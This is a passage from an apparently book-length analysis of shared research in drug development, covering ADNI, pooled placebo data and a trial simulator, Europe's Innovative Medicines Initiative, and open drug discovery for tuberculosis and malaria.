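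The institute settled the access rules before the study began. Neither the investigators nor the companies would get early access to the data, and nobody would hold intellectual property rights over the data. Any qualified researcher can apply to use the data, including those at companies that never contributed.

Like the members of the Structural Genomics Consortium, the companies that helped fund ADNI had a say in its research. According to a review by Albala, Appelmans and colleagues (2024), many of them drug company employees, the private funders commented on grant applications, paid for extra projects and chose new measures for ADNI to try. One was a memory test taken on a computer at home, which participants completed more than 3,000 times without supervision. Another was a 15-minute test of how well people handle money. Participants with more amyloid, a protein that builds up in the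 brain in Alzheimer's, did worse on it.

ADNI has since dropped both tests. It dropped the first because a separate study found it less sensitive than expected in people with mild impairment. Sharing such results is useful because several companies might otherwise each have built a trial around a test that was not good enough.

ADNI had received $145 million of public money and $65 million of private money by the time its funding changed in 2022. By 2023 researchers had downloaded its data more than 7 million times and used them in over 4,400 published papers. Travaglia and Hoffmann, who work for the foundation that managed the private funding, maintain that none of the recently approved Alzheimer's drugs would have been possible without ADNI. This is difficult to test because those drugs also depended on much other research. ADNI's effect on how companies run trials is easier to see, since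 trials now routinely use amyloid scans, which ADNI helped to refine, to exclude people without Alzheimer's.

### Pooled placebo data and a trial simulator

ADNI collected new data, but drug companies already had records from years of Alzheimer's trials, most of them unsuccessful. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit founded in Arizona in 2005, persuaded some companies to pool these records. In 2008 it formed a coalition of companies, regulators and academics to work on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and in 2010 it opened a database. By 2013 the database held anonymous records of 6,500 patients from 24 trials, according to Alzforum's *AD Trial Simulation Tool Receives Regulators' Blessings*.

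All these patients came from control groups and had received a placebo, in some cases on top of standard treatment. Companies release such records more readily, and can do so while the drug is still in development, because the records show how the disease progresses but reveal almost nothing about the drug. A rival might learn from treated patients' records which doses worked or caused side effects. Outsiders could also reanalyse those records and dispute the company's claims, which gives the public a reason to want them and the company a reason to hesitate.

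C-Path used the database to build a simulator that lets a company try out a trial on a computer before running it. The simulator tracks patients' scores on a standard test of memory and thinking called ADAS-Cog, which runs from 0 to 70, with higher scores for sicker patients. This was the only measure that all the sources had collected consistently. Romero, Ito and colleagues (2015), in *The future is now*, describe a model in which a patient's score s rises along an S-shaped curve:

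ln(s / (70 − s)) = a + bt

In this equation, t is time, a sets the patient's starting score, and b is the speed of the disease. A drug that only relieves symptoms lowers a, so the patient improves but then declines as fast as before. A drug that slows the disease lowers b, so its benefit keeps growing. The simulator adds a temporary improvement from the placebo and the chance that a patient will drop out. It then runs the same simulated trial many times and calculates the proportion of runs that detect the drug's effect, which is called the trial's power.

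Romero and colleagues simulated a drug that relieves symptoms about as well as donepezil, an established Alzheimer's treatment. An ordinary 12-week trial with 150 patients, half of them on placebo, had an 82 per cent chance of detecting the drug's effect. A crossover trial, in which each patient takes the drug for six weeks and the placebo for another six, had an 89 per cent chance with only 60 patients. But the crossover trial underestimated the drug's effect at 24 weeks by about 17 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the ordinary trial, in which patients took the drug for twice as long. The crossover trial would suit a company that only wants to know whether the drug works.

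The model was weakest on the drugs that companies most wanted to test, those meant to slow the disease. The database had no treated patients, so the modellers estimated drug effects from published summaries of 73 trials, which covered only drugs that relieve symptoms. No drug had yet been shown to slow the disease, so the team and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to agree on what the effect of one would look like.

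In June 2013 the FDA (2013) judged the simulator fit for use in planning trials in mild to moderate Alzheimer's, and its European counterpart endorsed it later that year. The FDA advised each company to update the model's assumptions for its own drug and warned that simulations might not settle how to design a trial. The endorsement still helped companies, because they could expect the regulators to understand the reasoning behind their plans. C-Path's *Session III Modeling* (2015) puts the process at 1,317 days, the exact time between C-Path's first meeting with the FDA in November 2009 and the FDA's decision.

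By then companies were turning to patients at earlier stages of the disease, whom the model did not cover. C-Path reported 140 approved users by January 2022, a respectable number for a specialised tool, but the count does not measure how many trials changed as a result. The database has probably been more useful than this first simulator. By November 2023 it had grown to 73 studies and more than 100,000 patient records, and it now included the scans and biomarkers that the older trials had lacked (Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*).

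### Using past patients in a new trial

Records of control patients from earlier trials can also replace some of the placebo group in a new trial. In Romero and colleagues' simulations, an 18-month trial needed about 400 patients on the drug and 400 on placebo to have an 85 per cent chance of detecting a drug that slows Alzheimer's by half. A company could instead recruit 400 patients for the drug and 200 for the placebo, and add the records of 200 similar patients from earlier trials. If the past patients are just like the new ones, the trial would be as powerful with 600 recruits as with 800, and 200 fewer people would spend 18 months on a placebo.

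The result will be biased if past and present patients differ. In this invented example, patients in the new trial worsen by 6 points over the 18 months on placebo and 3 on the drug, so the drug's true benefit is 3 points. The table shows what the company would find if the past patients had worsened at a different rate.

| Average worsening of the past patients | Average for the combined placebo group | Apparent benefit of this drug | Apparent benefit of a useless drug |
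|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5 points | 2 points | −1 point |
| 6 points | 6 points | 3 points | 0 points |
| 8 points | 7 points | 4 points | 1 point |

In the last row, a useless drug seems to work. A larger trial with the same mix of patients would only make the false result look more certain. Randomisation normally prevents this because assigning the drug by chance tends to make the two groups alike. Past patients may differ from those in the trial because doctors diagnosed them less accurately, gave them other treatments or worked in other countries.

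If the 200 new placebo patients worsen much more slowly than the past patients did, statisticians can give the past patients less weight or leave them out, although the trial then loses some statistical power.

Spiegel, Berres and colleagues (2011), in *For debate*, proposed running Alzheimer's prevention trials without new placebo patients. A mathematical model based on ADNI would forecast how each patient would have done without the drug. They considered it ethically problematic to keep people at risk of dementia on a placebo for 18 months or longer. But a trial with no placebo group loses both randomisation and a check on the model's forecasts, and ADNI's volunteers may not resemble the new trial's patients. Berres, Monsch and Spiegel (2021), in *Using historical data to facilitate clinical prevention trials in Alzheimer disease?*, therefore compared five sets of patients to find a more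 general model. *Threshold-crossing*, a paper on replacing control groups with past data, recommends the approach only for carefully selected cases where a randomised trial is impractical.

Companies are most likely to share placebo data in rare diseases, because there may be too few patients for each company to fill its own placebo group. Researchers and patient advocates have drawn up a common plan for trials in vanishing white matter, a rare brain disease. Under the plan, described in *Core protocol development for phase 2/3 clinical trials in the leukodystrophy vanishing white matter*, each company gives its placebo records to a separate research organisation when its trial ends and receives those from all the trials that finished earlier. Every trial collects the same core data, which should make the patients easier to compare. The drawback is that the first company to finish receives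 no records in return.

### TransCelerate's shared trial procedures

Drug companies founded the non-profit TransCelerate BioPharma in 2012 to deal with the practical side of trials. It had 18 members in 2016, including Pfizer, Merck and Roche (Brennan, 2016, *TransCelerate Progress on Trial Efficiencies Unimpeded by Pharma Regulators*), and it still has 18. Its members have worked on common data standards and on a network for obtaining one another's medicines, which they need when testing their own drugs against existing treatments.

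More recently, members have tried to make trials simpler. Galuchie and Smith (2025), in *TransCelerate and Tufts CSDD Uncover Opportunities to Rethink Data Collection and Optimize Protocol Design*, present a method for deciding which tests a trial needs and how often to run them. Unnecessary tests cost the company money and take up the time of patients and hospital staff. A company gains little by keeping such a method to itself, especially if the hospitals it uses also work for its competitors.

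TransCelerate's members also compare their performance without exposing individual trials, much as SEMATECH's members did with their factories. For *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials*, companies reported various measures of quality from past trials, leaving out anything that identified the trials. An independent consultant combined the figures and adjusted them so that no single company had too much influence on the results.

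TransCelerate has its own pool of data on control patients, covering more than 67,000 people from about 90 trials in 11 areas of medicine, according to MedPath's *Clinical Trial Data Sharing Initiatives Drive Innovation and Efficiency in Drug Development*. Contributions are voluntary, so a member can take more data than it gives. According to TransCelerate's *What Is DataCelerate®?*, only member companies and those of a sister organisation have access. This excludes other companies and the university researchers who produced much of the work on ADNI's data. TransCelerate credits the pool with speeding up drug development, but checking this would require comparing trials that used the data with similar ones that did not.

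### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

In 2014 the NIH, the FDA, and several drug companies and charities launched the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, which the Foundation for the NIH manages. It begins earlier in drug development than the other three bodies, with the search for targets. *AD Informer Set* describes the two original parts of the partnership's Alzheimer's programme. One added scans for tau, another protein that builds up in the disease, to two prevention trials. The other looked for new drug targets in patient samples.

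The Alzheimer's researchers must release their data every six months, even if their findings are unpublished. They post it on an open website, which *The AD Knowledge Portal* describes as a way for others to test early which discoveries hold up. This schedule is slower than that of the Structural Genomics Consortium, which releases each structure as soon as it is solved, but much faster than waiting for a journal. Companies can all start work on a new target at about the same time and compete on the drugs they make for it.

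A similar programme for Parkinson's disease followed in 2018. It combined data on eight groups of patients from separate studies so that researchers could look for patterns too weak to show up in any one group. *PDualNet*, for example, trains a model on these data to predict how a patient's symptoms will progress. Such research is the partnership's clearest result so far. It will take much longer to learn whether the new targets lead to better medicines.

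### How much researchers reuse trial data

Several platforms share data from trials that companies and universities ran for their own purposes. Project Data Sphere, which opened in 2014, specialises in cancer and at first held mainly data from control groups. In one contest, 50 teams used data from control patients in four prostate cancer trials to predict survival. The YODA Project at Yale University had 334 randomised trials in July 2019, according to *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use of clinical trial data*. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, an industry-backed site, had 2,123 in January 2020. Vivli, launched in 2018, is the largest such collection in the world, according to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*.

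Large collections of patient data are not always widely used. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that a repository run by the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, which has data on almost 350,000 people from 100 trials, received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016. Thirty per cent of them, or about 110, led to a publication. By comparison, ADNI data led to more than 4,400 papers in roughly the same length of time. The comparison is rough because the two cover different diseases. But ADNI had a clear advantage because its organisers planned it for outside users, whereas most trials collect only the data needed to judge one treatment.

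Companies can also refuse requests for trial data, and Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* lists those they have turned down, including two to Roche for data to predict lung cancer survival from tumour DNA in the blood. The drug industry adopted common principles for sharing trial data in 2013, but *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing by pharmaceutical companies* found that companies still differ in what they share, when and on what terms.

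Some limits on data sharing protect patients. People who joined a trial of one drug may not have agreed to let other companies study their records. When TransCelerate's data pool began, Applied Clinical Trials' *TransCelerate Launches Two New Global Initiatives* reported that it has to stay within what patients consented to. Companies also remove names and other identifying details. With a rare disease, a patient's age and hospital might be enough to identify them, but a researcher may need those details to match past patients with new ones. Vivli therefore lets researchers download some data and makes them analyse the rest inside a secure system.

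Sharing patient data takes time because lawyers have to agree on terms and someone has to convert old records to a common format. Some of the data in C-Path's first simulator came from trials that were nearly two decades old, and doctors had since gained better ways to diagnose the disease.

### Who pays in 2026

The US government's National Institute on Aging awarded ADNI $147 million for the five years from September 2022 and became its only funder, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2022), a charity that took over running the companies' advisory board. Companies still have a voice in the study through the board, for a small fee that covers its meetings. This is a good bargain for them, but it leaves ADNI without another source of money, and the grant ends in July 2027. In September 2026, ADNI's home page, *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative*, carried a notice that the data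 repository was under review and might change to comply with "Administration directives".

By contrast, the FDA's share of C-Path's funding has fallen. According to C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement*, the FDA supplied 43 per cent, or $20.7 million, in the 2025 financial year, and the other $27.3 million came from outside government. The FDA's share had been 56 per cent in an earlier year. Companies pay fees to take part, and according to Citeline's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model*, a previous chief executive, Carolyn Compton, let those fees cover overheads when government funding was declining.

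TransCelerate's member companies pay for its work. The Accelerating Medicines Partnership raises money separately for each disease, from the NIH, companies and charities. For Parkinson's, the contributors have included GSK, Pfizer, Sanofi and the Michael J. Fox Foundation. Johnson & Johnson funds YODA and supplies most of its trials.

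## The Innovative Medicines Initiative and its successor, 2008 to 2026

In Europe, taxpayers and drug companies have each paid roughly half the cost of a large programme of shared research since 2008. That year the European Union and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents the large drug companies, set up the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) to make drug development more efficient. IMI had no laboratories of its own and funded projects, each run by a consortium of companies, universities, small firms and others. The projects included MELLODDY, which trained shared models on rival companies' data, and UNITE4TB, which tests tuberculosis treatments. IMI's second phase began in 2014, and the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) replaced IMI in 2021.

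### Who pays

The EU pays universities, small firms and patient organisations for their work on projects. EFPIA's member companies receive no public money and must match the EU's spending, mostly with in-kind contributions. In the second phase, companies and other contributors provided slightly more than the EU, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), prepared by the consultancy Prognos. The 2021 regulation that set up IHI, published on EUR-Lex, gives its budget.

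| | EU | Industry associations' members | Charities and other contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMI, first phase | €936 million | €914 million | none counted |
| IMI, second phase | €1,452 million | €1,300 million | €203 million |
| IHI (planned) | up to €1,200 million | at least €1,000 million | up to €200 million to be matched |

Universities received 53 per cent of the EU's money in the second phase, non-profit research organisations 23 per cent and small firms 12 per cent.

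IMI balanced public and private money across the whole programme, so a single project could rely mainly on one or the other. IHI normally requires participants to cover at least 45 per cent of each project's costs. When IHI names companies in advance that must take part in a project, those companies cannot receive EU money for it, and neither can any other firm with annual sales of €500 million or more.

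### What a company's contribution is worth

EFPIA's companies gave €1,152 million of their second-phase contribution in kind and €148 million in cash. The EU regulation, as reproduced by Eurlexa, values in-kind contributions at the eligible costs a company incurs, minus any public funding. If a company assigns two chemists to a project for a year and each costs it €150,000, it has contributed €300,000, regardless of how useful their work is.

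Such figures are hard for outsiders to check. An auditor can compare the hours a company claims with its payroll, but cannot easily tell whether the company would have done the work anyway. About a fifth of EFPIA's in-kind contributions in the second phase came from outside the EU, which probably made checking harder. Universities also complained that applicants had to prove their expertise, but nobody assessed the companies' expertise when choosing projects.

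IHI has added a category of contribution, "additional activities", that may be even harder to verify. Companies can count work such as spreading or applying a project's results for up to two years after the project ends. These activities can make up as much as 40 per cent of industry's in-kind contributions. On provisional figures for the first three calls for proposals, they came to about €22 million of the €193 million that industry and other partners promised.

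The Commission's evaluators calculated that each euro of EU money in the second phase brought in €1.035 from companies and other contributors. They pointed out that the matching rule largely determined this result. The ratio shows that companies reported enough costs to match the EU's money, but it does not measure how much research they did beyond what they would have done alone.

### From a topic to a signed contract

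Most of IMI's second-phase calls for proposals, 16 out of 23, had two stages. A typical project started like this:

1. Companies, the Commission or outsiders suggested a topic. Interested companies drafted the description and promised staff and other resources.
2. The Commission, national representatives and a scientific committee commented on the draft, and IMI's governing board approved the call.
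3. Universities, small firms, patient groups and public bodies formed competing teams and applied. Independent reviewers helped to choose the winner.
4. The winning team joined the companies, and together they wrote a full proposal.
5. The partners signed a grant agreement with IMI, which set the compulsory rules, and a project agreement among themselves, which covered management, money and intellectual property.

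IMI funded 123 projects from 579 eligible proposals in its second phase. The average project had 25 participants, including about six EFPIA companies. The average time from the application deadline to a signed grant was usually within the 245-day target, though it reached 270 days in 2017.

Letting companies choose the topics first avoided a long argument about the boundary, but it left the universities in a weak negotiating position. In a single-stage call, by contrast, companies and academics form a consortium before applying. IMI used these calls for emergencies such as Ebola and Covid-19, and IHI wants to use them more often. But applicants may have only three months to find partners willing to cover 45 per cent of the costs.

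### Who owns the results and who can use them

IMI let its participants patent what they discovered, unlike the Structural Genomics Consortium. Under its original rules, each partner kept its background and owned the results it produced. Partners who produced something together owned it jointly, unless they agreed otherwise. A guidance note from the Innovative Medicines Initiative (2010) explains who else could use this material:

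| Purpose | Who could ask for access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the project | Partners | Free |
| Research use | Partners and their affiliated companies | Free, or on "fair and reasonable" terms |
| Research use | Anyone else | "Fair and reasonable" terms |
| Commercial use | Anyone | The owner could refuse |

These rights covered all results that served the project's objectives, but they covered background only if partners had listed it in the project agreement and others needed it to use the results. A partner that accidentally discovered something outside those objectives owned it and did not have to share it.

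"Research use" covered much more than the phrase suggests, including clinical trials, work on manufacturing a drug and applications for regulatory approval. In an example from the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Clarification Note* of 2009, a company that used a biomarker to test its drug in patients was doing research, but one that sold the biomarker as a diagnostic kit was exploiting it commercially.

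Suppose a university contributed a strain of mice, and the consortium used the mice to find a protein in the blood that showed whether a treatment was working. A drug company could measure that protein in trials of its own drug, and could ask to use the mice if it needed them to interpret the measurements. If the company wanted to sell a blood test for the protein, it would have to negotiate with whoever owned the discovery.

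### The universities object

In July 2010 the European University Association and other research bodies said that many organisations had stayed away from IMI's first two calls because of its funding and patent rules. Their statement, quoted in ScienceGuide's *Medicijninnovatie onder druk* (2010), described participation as "well below potential". That September the League of European Research Universities (LERU, 2010) sent IMI a harsher letter on behalf of 22 universities, including Oxford, Cambridge and Heidelberg. The trade publication Pink Sheet covered the letter under the headline *Europe's top universities threaten €2 billion pharma innovation project boycott*.

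LERU's first complaint was that universities lost money. For every €100 they spent directly on research, IMI let them claim another €20 for overheads, then paid 75 per cent of the total. They therefore received €90, less than their direct spending. The EU's ordinary research programme allowed €60 for overheads, so at the same 75 per cent rate it would have paid €120.

LERU also objected to the intellectual property terms:

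- Nobody monitored whether companies kept to research use, so a university might never learn that a company owed it money.
- Companies refused to list the affiliates that would also have access.
- Access rights had no time limit. A university could not promise a start-up the exclusive use of an invention if another company might ask for access years later.
- Companies' lawyers would not negotiate over a standard contract that EFPIA had drafted.

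Most academic partners had responded by bringing as little background as possible. Some universities had also introduced strict checks on IMI applications, after which most of their scientists withdrew. LERU concluded that "IMI shows how a private-public partnership should not be set up."

IMI in effect replied two months later with a guidance note, stating that the standard contract was only a starting point and that free access was not the default. Partners could set time limits among themselves and ask for a list of one another's affiliates. But IMI would not let them set a deadline for outsiders to request access, because it wanted new methods to spread quickly through the industry. In *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) in Collaborative Drug Development in the EU*, IMI's scientific and legal managers, Laverty and Poinot (2014), also defended a flexible approach.

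The universities were still dissatisfied with the rules, despite their flexibility on paper. In a second letter, LERU (2013) described a project in which all the partners, including the companies, had agreed to limit access to some software to five years after the project. IMI struck out the limit. LERU did not explain whether the limit applied to outsiders or only to the partners; the guidance would have ruled out a limit for outsiders. LERU also said that companies still expected free access.

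The funding terms improved in two steps. From December 2011, institutions that could calculate their full costs could claim all their indirect costs, but most universities did not keep accounts that allowed this. The second phase adopted the funding rules of the EU's new research programme, which paid all direct costs plus a flat 25 per cent of that amount for indirect costs. This resolved LERU's main financial complaint. The intellectual property terms remained contentious, and an expert group that reviewed the second phase in 2017 recommended making them more flexible.

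Leading universities stayed away only briefly. Half of the universities in second-phase projects were among the top 1 per cent of participants in the EU's wider research programme. Oxford, one of the universities behind LERU's letters, took part in 38 projects, more than any other academic institution.

### What the evaluators could measure

The 2017 expert group thought IMI's main achievement was getting competing companies to work with one another and with universities and small firms. It found many other developments promising but could not measure them. IMI then revised its performance targets, and Prognos checked the results for the 2024 evaluation. Prognos used IMI's own reports and project data, two new case studies, one earlier case study, and interviews with 20 people who ran, advised or carried out the programme.

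| Measure for the second phase | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project outputs, such as drug candidates, biomarkers and databases, that reached a significant milestone | 50 | 439 |
| New tools and processes used by participating companies | 50 | 524 |
| New ways to classify diseases or groups of patients | 30 | 46 |
| Publications with authors from different sectors | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| Projects that made resources available to outsiders | 50% | 58% |
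| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |
| Projects involving patient or health professionals' organisations | 80% | 63% |
| Small firms' share of all project places | 20% | 16% |

IMI beat two of its targets about ninefold or tenfold, which suggests that those targets were far too low. The total of 524 tools is also a poor measure of their value, because a new standard form and a new biomarker each count as one tool. All the targets that IMI missed were for bringing in participants other than large drug companies and universities.

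Prognos found that projects had completed 24 regulatory procedures, such as getting a regulator to endorse a new research method. That is better evidence of usefulness because it comes from an outside body. Papers from both phases were cited about twice as often as the world average.

The evaluators could not determine whether the programme was worth its cost, because many of its benefits had yet to appear, it had several different aims, and they knew of no similar programme to compare it with. They found that administration was cheap, at about 4.5 per cent of the EU's contributions.

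### An Ebola vaccine and a trial that never started

IMI's clearest success was its response to the Ebola epidemic that struck West Africa in 2014. It quickly issued a call for proposals and funded eight projects, some of which supported successive trials of a Johnson & Johnson vaccine. European regulators authorised the vaccine in 2020. The epidemic was long over by then, but the vaccine was available for later outbreaks.

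The project's main result was one company's product, which is unusual for precompetitive research. But few companies expected to make much money from an Ebola vaccine, so that company's rivals had little to lose. IMI's PREFER project is more typical. It developed methods for finding out what patients want from a treatment, and the European Medicines Agency endorsed its framework in 2022. Any company can use such methods without helping a particular competitor's drug.

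The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia project (EPAD) shows how difficult it is to go further. It started in 2015 with €64 million and 39 partners, and aimed to test drugs on people who had early signs of the disease but not yet dementia. EPAD planned a platform trial, in which several drugs share one set of procedures and one placebo group. Testing three drugs in separate trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo, would take 600 patients, while a platform trial would take 400 because the three drugs share one placebo group of 100.

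EPAD also aimed to find suitable patients before the trial began. According to Dementia Partnerships' *European Prevention of Alzheimer’s Dementia*, it planned to register about 24,000 people, follow 6,000 of them and invite about 1,500 to join the trial. EPAD reported a register of more than half a million people, but it recruited only 2,096 for the follow-up study, and 90 had completed a three-year visit when the study closed in 2020. Some people with mild memory problems left early, preferring to join a drug trial elsewhere.

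EPAD never tested a drug. In *The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia Programme* (2022), members of the consortium explain that companies liked the idea of a platform trial but did not want a university as its sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for the trial. A company would have had to hand over control of the trial that might decide its drug's future. The partners also struggled to agree on a legal framework. The pandemic then made it much harder to find money to continue.

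Researchers anywhere can apply for EPAD's data and samples, and by 2022 they had made more than 200 requests for the data. The project's trained sites and trial plans are also available for future studies. The companies had been willing to share patients, methods and even a placebo group, but not control over a test of their own drugs. Planners could have asked them about sponsorship before building the rest of the platform.

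### Whose priorities the programme served

LERU's broader criticism was that the Commission paid universities to research the industry's priorities, on terms that favoured the industry, and that companies could then use the results outside Europe. The Commission's evaluators confirmed part of this, finding that companies proposed most of the second phase's priorities, while the Commission and advisory bodies were formally consulted. People interviewed for the 2017 review had also complained that IMI's planning lacked transparency and that some consortia seemed to have a better chance of winning.

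However, the companies did not have complete control, because the EU and industry each held half the votes on the governing board and decisions needed 75 per cent, so either side could block the other. The research topics do not look purely commercial either. Infectious diseases, including Ebola, Covid-19 and antibiotic-resistant infections, accounted for 36 per cent of the second phase's spending. IMI addressed 11 of the 12 areas in which the World Health Organization had called for new medicines, leaving out only osteoarthritis.

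IMI defended wide access for companies as the quickest way to get new methods into drug development. EFPIA's *Innovative Health Initiative* likewise presents the partnership as a way to tackle Europe's most pressing health problems and turn research into benefits for patients. Companies are more likely to contribute good staff to a project they want and to use its results, which is a practical reason to let them choose. But without a cost-effectiveness estimate, it remains unclear whether the public gets a fair return.

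IHI has responded to some of the criticism. Anyone can now suggest a topic through its website, although industry and the Commission must still agree on what to fund. Participants must also make products based on a project's clinical studies "affordable, available and accessible to the public at fair and reasonable conditions". This could help patients, but the rule sets no price, and it would probably not cover a drug that a company discovers with a shared laboratory method and then tests in its own trials.

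### Medical devices and the years after 2027

The 2017 reviewers urged IMI to involve more industries, because new treatments increasingly depend on diagnostic tests, scanners and software as well as drugs. In one second-phase project, Mobilise-D, researchers used wearable sensors to measure how patients walk. Drug companies could use these measurements in trials but needed engineers to help develop them. Device makers could already join projects, but had no seat on the governing board.

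The members of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) include the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) and the associations for medical technology, medical imaging and biotechnology. This mix adds more vertical cooperation to a programme that had centred on rivals making the same kind of product. *Boosting innovation for a competitive European health ecosystem* (2025), a draft IHI call, confirms that the work must still be precompetitive.

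The new partnership started slowly. New EU rules prevented companies in some non-EU countries from signing grants as ordinary participants. The rules initially affected Switzerland, the home of Roche and Novartis, and IHI lost time finding a way around them. The EU also lowered the limit on such countries' in-kind contributions from 30 to 20 per cent, to encourage companies to do more research in Europe. By June 2023 IHI had selected 16 projects towards its goal of launching at least 30 by 2030.

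IHI can launch calls until the end of 2027, or the end of 2028 in exceptional cases, and its last projects should finish by the end of 2031. Uppsala University's *EU* page on health funding lists the thirteenth call under 2027. What happens after IHI depends on the EU's next research programme, due to start in 2028. COCIR, the medical imaging association, has published a joint statement calling for protected health funding, less paperwork and a clearer process for choosing topics.

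## Open drug discovery for tuberculosis, malaria and neglected diseases, 2008 to 2026

Tuberculosis (TB) kills more than a million people a year, but drug companies have little to gain from developing drugs for it. *New Approaches to Filling the Gap in Tuberculosis Drug Discovery* (Casenghi, Cole and Nathan, 2007) reports that only three of the 1,556 new drugs that reached the world market between 1975 and 2004 were for TB. *The TB Drug Accelerator* (Duncan, 2024) puts the price of the standard treatment, a six-month course of four old drugs, at about $30. About 10 million people fell ill with TB in 2019. If all of them had bought a course, the makers of the four drugs would have shared only about $300 million in sales.

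A company in such a market loses little by showing its molecules to a rival. Governments and charities also pay for many of the trials, which weakens Stephen Eck's objection to sharing, that nobody would pay for the final trials of a drug anyone could copy. Companies have therefore shared compounds, and even drug candidates, that they would keep secret in cancer research. Some have shared them within a closed group on agreed terms, while others have published them for anyone to use.

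### The TB Drug Accelerator

The Gates Foundation organised the TB Drug Accelerator (TBDA), which formally began work in 2012 with nearly $20 million from the foundation, according to World Pharma Today. The seven founding companies were Abbott, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Eli Lilly, GSK, Merck and Sanofi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pharma cos join research institutions to speed up discovery*. The companies opened parts of their compound collections to one another and to four research institutions, and agreed to work together on the best molecules regardless of who owned them. By April 2026 the group had more than 20 partners, according to the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine (LSTM, 2026), which had just joined.

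Members sign a data-sharing agreement and disclose their results and chemical structures within the group. They meet twice a year, and a management team oversees their projects as a single portfolio to avoid duplication. Companies work on each other's compounds, so one company's chemists might improve a molecule from another's collection while a university tests it in mice (Berthel 2017, *Tuberculosis Drug Accelerator*). In return for the foundation's money, members commit to making any resulting drugs available worldwide.

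Even in this group, companies were careful about what they revealed. Gold, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of β-Lactams Active against Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, describe a project in which GSK, Sanofi, Merck and Lilly pooled about 8,900 relatives of penicillin. Companies had made thousands of these molecules over the decades but hardly ever tried them on TB, because scientists assumed they would not work. The partners disclosed the structures gradually:

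1. Each company sent its compounds to an outside laboratory under code numbers, so only the owner knew what they were.
2. The laboratories tested them, and the partners chose 1,968 for further tests. Each company checked its own results and looked for legal obligations that might prevent it from sharing a compound.
3. The companies gave the structures to the laboratory at Weill Cornell Medicine that was coordinating the tests, and to the people who ran the shared database.
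4. The companies confirmed in writing which structures the other partners could see. They released 638, about a third.

In the first tests, 18 per cent of the compounds stopped most of the bacteria's growth. The four collections contained almost no duplicates, so pooling them gave the laboratories far more variety than any one company could have offered. But only one compound went on to work in infected mice, and it needed further chemistry before it could become a drug candidate.

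### What the closed group has produced

The TBDA aimed to find five candidates ready for safety testing within five years. By March 2017 it had three. Its screens had found more than 200 families of active molecules, with about 30 in early development and about ten in the last stage of chemical improvement. Duncan reported that by March 2024 the group had produced 12 candidates for human trials, seven of which were still active in trials up to phase II.

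It is unclear how many of these drugs would exist without the TBDA. All three of the early candidates came from the TB Alliance, a non-profit that was already developing TB drugs. *The Tuberculosis Drug Accelerator at year 10* (Aldridge and Barros-Aguirre, 2021) credits the TBDA with new targets, candidates and laboratory methods, but the TBDA's own members wrote this review.

TBI-223, one of the three early candidates, has moved slowly through trials. The TB Alliance and a Chinese institute developed it as a safer alternative to linezolid, an antibiotic of the same class that works against drug-resistant TB but can damage nerves and blood cells. Chemists already knew this class, so they probably did not need the TBDA's screens to find TBI-223. In March 2017 Berthel expected human trials to start within 18 months. More than eight years later, TBI-223 was only in phase II and the trial combining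 it with two other drugs was temporarily suspended, according to the *2025 Tuberculosis Treatment Pipeline Report* (McKenna, 2025). The portfolio that the TB Alliance (2026) published in March still included that trial.

Merck discovered two TB molecules that the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit, took over for development, according to Scrip's *Merck & Co. And Gates Foundation Drug Hunters Hopeful*. A company would rarely hand over such candidates in a profitable field. GSK stopped work on another TB drug, GSK-286, after it caused side effects in phase I.

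The TBDA has missed its most ambitious goal, which was to show by 2024 that a combination of three new drugs could cure TB in a month. The best results in 2026 were for treatments lasting four months.

### Projects that publish everything

In 2010 GSK published the structures of more than 13,500 molecules that had slowed the growth of the malaria parasite in laboratory tests. It had found them by testing nearly 2 million compounds. Most of the molecules came from GSK's own earlier research, and outsiders had never seen those. Novartis and St. Jude, an American children's hospital, released similar lists. Anyone could use the data without joining a group or signing a contract.

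Biologists who cannot make the molecules have limited use for a list of structures. In 2011 the Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit, chose 400 compounds from these lists and sent them free to laboratories that asked. It called the set the Malaria Box and required only that users publish their results. Almost 200 research groups had received it by the time Wesley Van Voorhis and many colleagues combined the results in 2016. For about a third of the compounds, they could suggest how the compound killed the malaria parasite. They also found that many of the compounds worked against other parasites, worms or bacteria. Because every group had tested the same 400 molecules, scientists could compare results from laboratories that had never worked together.

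The chemist Matthew Todd started Open Source Malaria at the University of Sydney in 2011. Its scientists post their laboratory notes online as they work, anyone can contribute, and nobody may patent the results. They began with molecules from GSK's list. In 2016 they reported that one group of molecules worked in mice when given by mouth, but lost the effect when they replaced an unstable part of the structure. Another group was very potent but dissolved poorly. Other chemists can see what has already been tried, including these two failures, which a company would probably have kept to itself.

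India's government research council launched the Open Source Drug Discovery programme in 2008 to find TB drugs, with a budget of about 1.5 billion rupees (roughly $35 million). Thousands of volunteers, many of them students, joined online, and some helped to catalogue what was known about the TB bacterium's genes. But many could work only at a computer, and a drug project also needs chemists, animal tests and years of steady funding. In 2012 *Open Drug Discovery Teams*, a paper on a chemistry app, said the programme had "no real international traction yet". The programme lost momentum in the following years.

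Neither Open Source Malaria nor the Indian programme has taken a new molecule of its own into human trials, while the TBDA counts 12 candidates. This does not show that secrecy works better, because the TBDA had the chemists and laboratories of several large drug companies, while Open Source Malaria ran on small grants and donated work. The comparison also leaves out any use other scientists have made of the published data, which they don't have to report. Still, it suggests that open data cannot replace a team whose job is to turn a molecule into a drug.

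### Testing drugs from different owners together

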